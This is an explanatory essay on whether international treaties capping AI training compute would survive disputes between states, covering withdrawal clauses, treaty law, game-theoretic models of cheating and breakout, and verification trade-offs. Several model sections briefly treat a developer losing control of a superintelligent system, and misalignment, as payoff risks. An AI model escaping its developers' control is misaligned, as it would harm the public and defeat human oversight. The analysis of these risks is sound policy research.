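# How international agreements limiting advanced AI could hold or break down when states are in dispute

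## What an AI agreement would limit, and the ways an agreement can end

An arms-control agreement is an agreement between states, binding or not, that limits weapons or militarily relevant technology, or their use. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon of the field, covers attempts to regulate both how much military force states accumulate and how they use it. Researchers have proposed such agreements for artificial intelligence. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to such an agreement, are rivals, so it would have to keep working during disputes between its parties and possibly during a war.

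As of late 2026, no binding treaty limits AI capabilities, and the understandings that the United States and China reached that year set up talks but no limits. The evidence on how a treaty would fare is therefore indirect. It comes from formal models, the histories of nuclear, naval, chemical and biological agreements, statistics on treaties, surveys and crisis games, the short record of AI accords, and draft treaties that no state has signed.

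### Capability limits and use limits

A capability limit restricts what anyone may build. The usual AI example is a ceiling on compute, the computing power used to train or run a system, measured in arithmetical operations or chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that amount.

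A use limit restricts what states do with a technology, but not the technology itself. One example is a rule that a human must take part in any decision to fire a weapon.

The difference matters most for verification, which is how parties check each other's compliance. To verify the rule about human decisions, inspectors would have to find out how officers and software divide decisions within a command system, and the state could change that arrangement the next day without moving any equipment. Chips are easier to track because, as Scher and colleagues argue, they are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training takes thousands of them. The data centres that house them are large and take months to build. Most proposed capability limits therefore apply to chips and data centres, although the proposers are worried about the software that runs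 on the chips.

A compute ceiling limits AI only indirectly. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues accept this and add restrictions on research. They would verify these partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which are weaker checks than counting chips.

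### What stability means

An agreement is stable if, after a shock, each party still prefers complying to cheating or leaving, and believes the others do too. The shock may be a military crisis, a technical surprise or a change of government. Each party's beliefs about the others matter because a state that would comply with a ceiling if its rival did may still start a secret project if it expects the rival to have one.

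Much of the worry about AI agreements concerns breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond. The temptation to break out depends partly on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the moment the other parties are convinced of it. It also depends on how much the cheater has gained by then. The threat of retaliation no longer deters a state that has gained a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish or resist it. A rival that foresees this may launch a preventive attack, which means using force now because it expects to be weaker later.

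A shock can be unrelated to the technology. Linkage means making compliance with one agreement depend on a dispute about something else. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

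Years without a crisis don't show that an agreement is stable, although people often assume they do, because a weak agreement can look the same as a strong one until something tests it. Limits can also survive a crisis. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's ceilings on warheads and delivery systems, though without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other did.

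Whether an agreement is still legally in force is also a poor guide to whether states are complying with it. The Biological Weapons Convention remained in force while the Soviet Union, a party to it, secretly developed the weapons it bans. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it.

### Five ways of failing

The AI examples that follow are invented. They suppose a treaty that caps training compute and opens large data centres to inspection.

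**Secret violation.** A violation is conduct that breaks an agreement while the party still claims to be bound by it. Suppose a government declares nine data centres to the inspectors and trains a forbidden model in a tenth, inside a naval base. The other parties keep complying and fall behind without knowing it. A violation can also be discovered, and what happens next depends on whether anyone acts.

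In a **suspension**, a party announces that it will stop performing some or all of its duties but does not leave the agreement. After a clash at sea, for example, a state might send the inspectors home, promise to keep observing the compute ceiling, and offer to readmit the inspectors once its rival lifts certain sanctions. The other parties then have to guess whether this is a pause or the first step of an exit. *Hard Times For Arms Control* (2022), from HCSS, a Dutch security research centre, gives an example of the latter: Russia "suspended" its observance of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew from participation eight years later.

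**Withdrawal**, also called denunciation, is a party's formal exit from a treaty, usually after a notice period. For example, a new government could give four months' notice, comply until the period ends, and use that time to prepare a training run that begins the next day. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* explains that when one party leaves a treaty among many states, the rest generally remain bound, whereas a treaty between two states ends for both. An AI treaty between only the United States and China would therefore end when either withdrew. A treaty with more parties would continue after either of them left, but it would limit much less AI development.

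**Expiry without renewal.** A treaty with a fixed term ends unless the parties act to renew it, so a dispute can end it just by making renewal awkward. For example, a ten-year compute cap might come up for renewal while two governments are quarrelling over an island. Neither objects to the cap, but neither wants its public to see it signing anything with the other, so the cap expires. New START would have expired on 5 February 2021, as *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* records, and the parties agreed only that January to extend it by five years. Finke adds that the damage can begin before the expiry date, because developers who feel sure that a treaty won't be renewed can use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of work afterwards.

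**A treaty can stop restraining states while it is still in force**, even if no state breaks it or leaves. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations. After six years of better algorithms, states could train the sort of system the treaty was meant to prevent while staying below that limit, and every inspection report would be clean. Compute ceilings are unusually vulnerable to this problem because they use computation as a proxy for capability. A treaty can also lose its effect because the parties stop applying it, which Helfer lists among the ways treaties end outside the formal rules.

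### The extraordinary-events clause

Most treaties on nuclear weapons run for an unlimited time and contain an extraordinary-events clause, which allows withdrawal. The clause first appeared in the partial test-ban treaty of 1963. As quoted in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, it lets a party leave on three months' notice to the others "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interest of its country".

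*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) reports that the negotiators had three fairly definite events in mind: a party breaking the treaty, a state outside it testing a weapon in a way that threatened a party, and an explosion that nobody could trace. The Soviet Union did not want the text to point at China, and the vague wording let the United States and the Soviet Union hint at such cases without naming anyone. All three have close counterparts in AI, where a dangerous system might come from a cheating party, an outsider, or a developer nobody can identify.

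The best-known version of the withdrawal clause is Article X in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's text of the 1968 treaty under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It kept the three-month notice period, but a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and say which events it regards as having put its supreme interests at risk. Dean Rusk, then the American secretary of state, mentioned the outbreak of war among the possible grounds, so the treaty was designed to allow a state to leave during a conflict.

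Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, divides the NPT's withdrawal clause into three tests: the events must be extraordinary, they must relate to the subject of the treaty, and they must jeopardize the state's supreme interests. The treaty defines none of these terms, and the departing state judges for itself whether it meets the tests. Its duty to act in good faith is the only legal check. The Security Council may treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace and respond with sanctions, but the treaty gives it no power to rule the withdrawal invalid. Evans thinks that even a state that gives inadequate notice has probably still left the treaty.

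Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, argue that the right to withdraw is qualified. The treaty's text supports them, since a party must first decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. But as long as the party makes that decision alone, the qualification mostly makes withdrawal more difficult diplomatically.

Writers disagree about whether a treaty should allow withdrawal at all. Sims argued in 1999 that states stay in a disarmament treaty partly because they expect it to last, and that a withdrawal clause can weaken that expectation. Finke argues nearly the opposite for AI, because governments may quickly change their views of its risks and benefits, and a government that cannot lawfully withdraw becomes more likely to cheat. Finke's argument seems stronger where cheating is hard to detect, because an open withdrawal at least warns the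 other states.

The notice period, Evans explains, gives the other parties time to change the departing state's mind and to prepare for its absence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, described in FAS's *Article IX*, also requires six months but has never entered into force. For AI, Finke suggests four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outside state obtained enough chips to match the leading parties and began to build, those parties would want to be free of the ceiling before it finished. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 agreements. A short period suits the state that leaves more than those that stay, so negotiators who fear an outsider will want a shorter one than negotiators who fear one another.

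### The general law of treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, printed in full by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), supplements each treaty's own clauses with general rules. Under Article 54, a treaty's own exit clause comes first. A party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer calls this rule an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an earlier version for the UN's International Law Commission, had listed disarmament treaties among those that bind indefinitely if they have no exit clause, but the drafters disagreed over his list and settled for the vaguer test. The parties to an AI treaty without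 an exit clause could therefore dispute whether they had a right to withdraw. According to Helfer, a state that tried to withdraw in breach of the rules would remain a party and might be in violation.

A material breach by one party can allow the others to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 defines such a breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If there are two parties, the injured one may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If there are more, all the other parties must agree to end it. A single state may still suspend its own duties if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes every party's position. A treaty capping AI training looks like one of that kind, because each party accepts the cap on the understanding that no rival is exceeding it.

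Article 62, on changed circumstances, is much narrower than the phrase suggests. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining duties. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. People are already writing about this possibility, so a government could hardly claim ten years later that nobody had foreseen it. Drafters who want it to be grounds for leaving would do better to write it into the exit clause.

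Under Article 65, a state that invokes one of these grounds must notify the other parties of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. The state may revoke its notice before it takes effect (Article 68), so it can use a notice of withdrawal to bargain. While a treaty is suspended, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct its return to operation (Article 72). It is hard to see how a state could meet that duty if it suspended a compute ceiling and trained a forbidden model, because the model would still exist when the suspension ended.

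The Convention gives the least guidance when relations are at their worst. If states break off diplomatic relations, their treaty duties continue unless the treaty cannot work without those relations (Article 63). Article 73 expressly leaves open what happens to a treaty when hostilities break out. Whether a limit on AI still bound two states at war with each other would depend first on what they had written into it.

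## Models of when a state prefers to comply, cheat or threaten to leave

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can combine the gain from cheating, the delay before the cheating is detected and the punishment that follows into a single condition for when a state prefers to comply. The numbers in the examples are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

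### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two states have agreed to cap AI training. Each state gets a payoff of c in every quarter that both comply. A state that cheats undetected gets d per quarter. Once the other state detects the cheating, the agreement collapses for good and each gets p per quarter. Cheating is tempting and collapse is bad for both, so d is larger than c, and c is larger than p.

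If the game lasted a single quarter, both states would cheat, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. If the game repeats, restraint can hold because a state that cheats now risks losing its future gains from the agreement.

Two more quantities then matter: the detection lag L, in quarters, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff one quarter away counts for 90% of its face value and a payoff two quarters away for 81%.

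A state that always complies gets c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1−δ). A state that cheats gets d for L quarters and p ever after, which adds up to [d(1−δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1−δ). Multiplying both totals by (1−δ) turns them into averages per quarter, so the state prefers to comply if

c ≥ d(1−δ^L) + pδ^L.

Collecting the terms in δ^L gives

δ^L ≥ (d−c)/(d−p).

The right-hand side is the quarterly gain from cheating divided by the drop that follows detection. If c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, it equals 2/4, or 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds with a lag of six quarters (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). With δ = 0.8, it holds with a lag of at most three quarters.

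Political tension can lower δ even if nobody becomes less patient. Suppose a government discounts the future by 2% a quarter and sees an 8% chance each quarter that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason, such as a war. It then weights future gains from restraint by 0.98 × 0.92, or about 0.9, for each quarter it has to wait. If a naval confrontation raises the 8% to 18%, the weight falls to about 0.8. The algebra stays the same, because after an unrelated collapse a state gets p whether or not it had been cheating. Inspectors who need five quarters to prove a violation were fast enough to deter cheating before the confrontation but are too slow after it, even though the technology and the inspections are the same.

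The model overstates how well the agreement would hold, for two reasons. It assumes that cheating ends the agreement permanently, which is the harshest punishment the model allows. A state that expects its rival to forgive it after a year has more reason to cheat. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which inspectors accuse a state that has complied.

### When cheating might win outright

So far the injured state can always punish the cheat by ending the agreement. Now suppose there is a chance q that the cheat has gained a decisive advantage by the time of detection, and that this advantage is worth w per quarter from then on. The condition for restraint becomes

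c ≥ d(1−δ^L) + δ^L[(1−q)p + qw].

Restraint is worth 3. With w = 10, δ = 0.9 and L = 2, the right-hand side is 1.76 + 7.29q, which exceeds 3 once q passes about 17%, so restraint fails above that point. Without the decisive advantage, a two-quarter lag was well within the limit. The table shows results for other lags.

| Detection lag (quarters) | Average value of cheating if q = 0, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.8 | Highest q at which restraint holds (w = 10, δ = 0.9) |
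|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.44 | 17% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.95 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.38 | 3.36 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.64 | 3.69 | 7% |
| 6 | 2.87 | 3.95 | 3% |
| 7 | 3.09 | 4.16 | none |

Above about 22%, restraint fails at every lag and every discount factor, because cheating then yields an average payoff above 3 both before and after detection. Patience usually supports cooperation in repeated games, but a patient state also values a lasting advantage more. The table probably understates the value of fast detection because it treats q and L as independent, whereas a longer lag gives the cheating state more time to build a lead and so raises q.

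The main formal reason to think that AI differs from warheads is that its returns may not diminish. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that extra warheads bring diminishing returns, because a state that can already destroy its adversary gains little from being able to do it twice. A few hundred hidden warheads would therefore leave q near zero between two large nuclear powers. AI research might instead bring increasing returns if a self-improving system pulls rapidly away from its rivals.

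*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. Its argument favours agreements that rely on verification. A state can suddenly abandon such an agreement, but its rival can do the same once it detects the breach, which makes it hard for the defector to build a large lead.

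The time available to respond to cheating may shrink even while every state complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading state and a follower six months behind. Either can secretly resume work, and monitoring has some chance each month of exposing it. Cheating succeeds for the follower if it overtakes the paused leader before the leader finds out and restarts. For the pause to hold, monitoring must be intensive enough to make cheating unattractive, but neither country can lose more from the monitoring than it gains from the pause.

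In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, compared with 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for an unanswered breakout. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, and a 32% chance of detection within that time is enough to deter it, although a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years of perfect compliance, a secret programme could catch up in 5.7 months, and deterring it would cost more than the pause is worth. The agreement stops being sustainable at about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start.

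Governments could easily miss this because the visible gap between the two countries' systems never changes. The margin is even smaller between similar rivals. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Some doubt that AI could confer a decisive advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would not free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A great many things must go right in a disarming first strike, and nobody can test one beforehand. The defender can disconnect its command systems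 from outside networks, use decoys and, if missile defences improve, smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and q is small.

A government's choice, however, depends on its own estimate of q. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. In the example above, a government that wrongly puts q at 25% will still break out, and a rival that suspects this may consider a preventive attack.

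A decisive advantage might also harm the state that gains it. Suppose the winner has a 40% chance of losing control of its system and values that outcome at −10 per quarter. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per quarter. With a two-quarter lag, restraint then holds however large q is.

### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this second reply into a rival account of the whole problem. They conclude that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. In such a dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to race.

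In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and a state that holds back alone to get 0, though their printed table appears to reverse these two. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the conclusion depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If it were 9, a state would need to think its rival at least as likely to hold back as to race. If it were above 10, no level of confidence in its rival's restraint would justify holding back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

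Katzke and Futerman adopt two premises from advocates of racing without defending them, including that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to develop it. Fearon's argument counts against this premise. If he is right, states lose their main reason to race, but the argument that a race would be ruinous also weakens. The states could then be in an ordinary rivalry with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

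They also assume that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A government that wants dominance for its own sake would value winning more than they assume. Even a government that only wants to survive might race if it has no agreement to rely on. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, so it builds one. They answer that an agreement would change this choice by making China's restraint credible, but that is true only if the agreement itself is credible.

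Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers of racing from these premises. A rival might attack the project before completion, the developer might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of a controlled ASI might overturn their own country's political order. The risk of attack depends on whether a rival notices in time and thinks force would work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control, although the payoffs depend heavily on it. The danger to the political order falls mainly on citizens. Officials who expect to control the system may count the extra power as a gain, and may be the ones who decide whether to race.

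The last premise is that inspectors could tell an ASI project from other AI work, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's argument that arms control is easiest when a technology has distinct military and civilian uses and plays little role in the ordinary economy. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, are more pessimistic about AI because they think its military and civilian versions are often functionally identical, so monitoring would intrude on economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that superintelligence is a narrower target for control than AI in general, but they concede that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, would make it harder to control.

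If a race is extremely dangerous, states are less tempted to cheat, but they may also be less willing to punish cheating. When Gan replaces his assumed risks with those of the scenario behind his model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement holds only from about month 6 to month 10.

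Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, treat the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. Which one applies depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe.

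For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the risk of racing to overtake it.

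Several of these models therefore differ mainly over the size of the danger, and less over logic. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines the two readings in a model that allows for returns earned along the way and for beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

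### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leading state that fears a laggard will gamble could try offering it technology in exchange for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's model. In each period of the model, each state decides whether to do research. Research may yield a discovery, may cause an accident that hurts both states, and at some unknown point produces "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the state that discovers it and lasting harm to the other. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both act as they would have without it, which usually means a race.

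A laggard that is far behind gains little by racing and a lot from the technology the leader shares, so it readily accepts the deal. But the leader has less reason to share with a laggard that poses no threat. Under some conditions, including high stakes and moderate benefits from ordinary AI advances, only an intermediate gap satisfies both sides, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, the deal holds when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

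Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader refused to share however large its lead, because it no longer feared a race enough to make sharing worthwhile.

If a deal depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard, a breakthrough by either side could push the gap outside the range in which the deal works. Stafford and Trager study one version in which the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and the leader shares on a fixed schedule. The gap then drifts, and the deal always has some chance of collapsing. In another version, the laggard can do research secretly, but the deal can still hold, for instance if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do serious damage.

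Sharing technology can keep a laggard from racing when cash would not. A leader that pays in cash keeps pulling ahead until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and races early, so the leader never offers the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

Near parity between states is usually a problem for agreements in the other models too. In Gan's model, near equals have little time to respond to cheating, and Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is greatest near parity. The models differ more about large gaps. A large gap gives the leader more time to respond in Gan's model, but it may remove the leader's motive to share anything in Stafford and Trager's.

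Stafford and Trager offer the NPT as a precedent, since the states that renounced nuclear weapons under it received help with civilian nuclear technology. The parallel is open to dispute. Dane Swango, whom they cite, denies that the United States was committed to such help when the treaty was made, and some studies they report link civilian assistance to later weapons programmes. The nuclear powers also already had the weapon, whereas the leader in the model is still trying to develop transformative AI, and the deal leaves it free to do so. The deal could prevent a dangerous race, but a government that thinks the technology itself is too dangerous would need a different agreement.

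### Threats to withdraw

A state that would rather stay in an agreement can still threaten to leave in the hope of better terms. Suppose an agreement is worth 60 to each of two states, A and B. If it collapses, B gets 30, and A gets either 50, which would make its threat to leave a bluff, or 65, which would make the threat real. Only A knows which is true. A demands a concession worth 6, perhaps the end of some export controls, which would leave A with 66 and B with 54.

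If B concedes, it gets 54 for certain. If B refuses, it keeps 60 when A is bluffing and drops to 30 when A is sincere. If A is sincere with probability s, refusing gives B 60 − 30s on average, which is more than 54 when s is below 20%. Suppose B correctly estimates s at 15%. B then refuses, and the agreement collapses 15% of the time, even though neither state has made a mistake given what it knew. In those cases, a concession would have left both better off, with 66 instead of 65 for A and 54 instead of 30 for B.

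A smaller demand wouldn't have saved the agreement. At 15%, B would concede at most 4.5, but a sincere A needs at least 5 to stay. A also can't prove its sincerity just by accepting a loss. A bluffer gains 6 if B believes it, while a sincere A gains only 1, so the bluffer would accept a larger loss to seem sincere.

To convince B, A needs a signal that it would lose little by sending if it were sincere, but a lot if it were bluffing. Preparing to operate outside the agreement is one such signal, because the preparations are useful only if A leaves. With AI, this could mean stockpiling chips or building data centres, which B might mistake for the start of a breakout. A formal notice of withdrawal is safer but less convincing, because a bluffer could also send one and then revoke it. Other governments were in a position much like B's when North Korea threatened to leave the NPT.

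A quarrel worsens the problem if it makes giving way more politically damaging. Suppose B's public would see the concession as surrender, so that B loses 9 by conceding while A still gains 6. B now refuses whenever s is below 30%. The quarrel may also make staying in the agreement less valuable to A, which would turn some bluffs into real threats.

Gan's model also includes a bargaining step, in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. But each side knows the other's payoffs, so suspicion of a bluff cannot cause the talks to fail.

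### What the models leave out

Modellers choose the payoffs in all these games, and the results depend heavily on inputs that people dispute. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control, and describes his dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs would make an agreement fail than for predicting whether it will fail.

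In Gan's game, the same payoffs that can support cooperation also leave mutual racing as an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. The payoffs therefore cannot determine which outcome two suspicious governments would reach. Most of the games also have only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would leave less room for a pause.

States are not single actors. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that competes for re-election on a four-year cycle while also playing against other states. A president could gain at home by leaving a treaty that serves the country well, or a military laboratory could begin work that its own foreign ministry would have opposed. The repeated game assigns each state a single value for each of c, d and p, but the officials who would benefit from cheating may be out of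 office by the time the agreement collapses.

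## Monitoring, false alarms and misread evidence

In the previous section's games, the speed of detection is fixed. In practice, governments negotiate over it, because each decides how much its rival may see. They can also misread the evidence they get.

### Why states refuse inspection

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often both gain by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. They try to explain why states refuse these inspections.

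Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than they came to check. Someone who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by attacking or rearming. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states reach no agreement, even if both want the limit.

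In their model, one state may arm secretly, and its rival rewards it for holding back with better terms in their other disputes. Without inspectors, the first state can be trusted to keep the bargain if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, as before, and λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon. If the work fails, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the agreement saves the two states together, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the work. The rival would learn of a new weapon, so the cheating state loses its reward whether it succeeds or gets caught. The left side is the largest expected loss the rival can threaten, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

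For example, suppose δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.05. The agreement then needs a detection chance of about 14% per period if λ is 10%, and about 34% if λ is 20%. Inspectors can raise the detection chance, but suppose that inspections thorough enough to push it above 25% would reveal enough to the rival to make an attack worthwhile. The two states could then limit the slower technology (λ = 10%) but not the faster one (λ = 20%).

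In the model, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying. Perfect monitoring would leave a cheating state in the same position as if there were no agreement, and both states prefer the agreement to having none. On this reasoning, even the prospect of a decisive advantage from AI need not rule out a treaty. The obstacle would be the militarily useful information that inspectors had to see to catch an attempt early. But the model also assumes that a single period of secret work rarely succeeds, which gives the rival time to react. A sudden leap in AI capability would violate that assumption.

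Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. At the time, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

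Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each side could count without inspections, although the two accepted inspections for the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they had found a less revealing way to do them.

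These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and their claim that Iraq and the United States would otherwise have avoided war is hard to test. They calculate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may explain only part of that spending.

They suggest that a third party could ease the problem by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that no intelligence service had penetrated it. Better satellites and sensors would reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies are easier to monitor from outside.

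### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe studied which technologies make the trade-off worse. They classify 24 weapons and weapon platforms by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, given a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when a technology is hard to distinguish, and they learn more about other things in the process when it is highly integrated.

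| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships, armoured vehicles: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

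A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making agreement possible, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the missiles. Both changes happened over the same years, so we can't tell from this episode alone which mattered more.

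Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group for arms control, because its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and it is highly integrated into both sectors. They recommend limits on behaviour, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their prediction about AI goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that merely enable or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors.

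The answer may also differ between kinds of AI activity. Large training projects are the most disputed case, partly because of disagreement over what inspectors would have to tell apart. If a treaty banned military training but allowed civilian training, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism would be well founded, because both use the same chips and methods. If a treaty limited all large training runs, whoever ordered them, inspectors would only have to distinguish those runs from other uses of the chips. Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project would be recognisable by its enormous data centres applies to this second kind of treaty.

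*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that even the second task could be difficult. A large training run today would probably take place in a few big data centres, but under a ban a state might spread it over many smaller ones, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with relatively few chips. How integrated training is also depends on the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the facilities and few state secrets are nearby. Commercial data centres fit that description better than military ones, though companies would still worry about industrial espionage. Large training runs therefore look more like nuclear technology than most AI does, but they could lose that advantage as training spreads to smaller sites.

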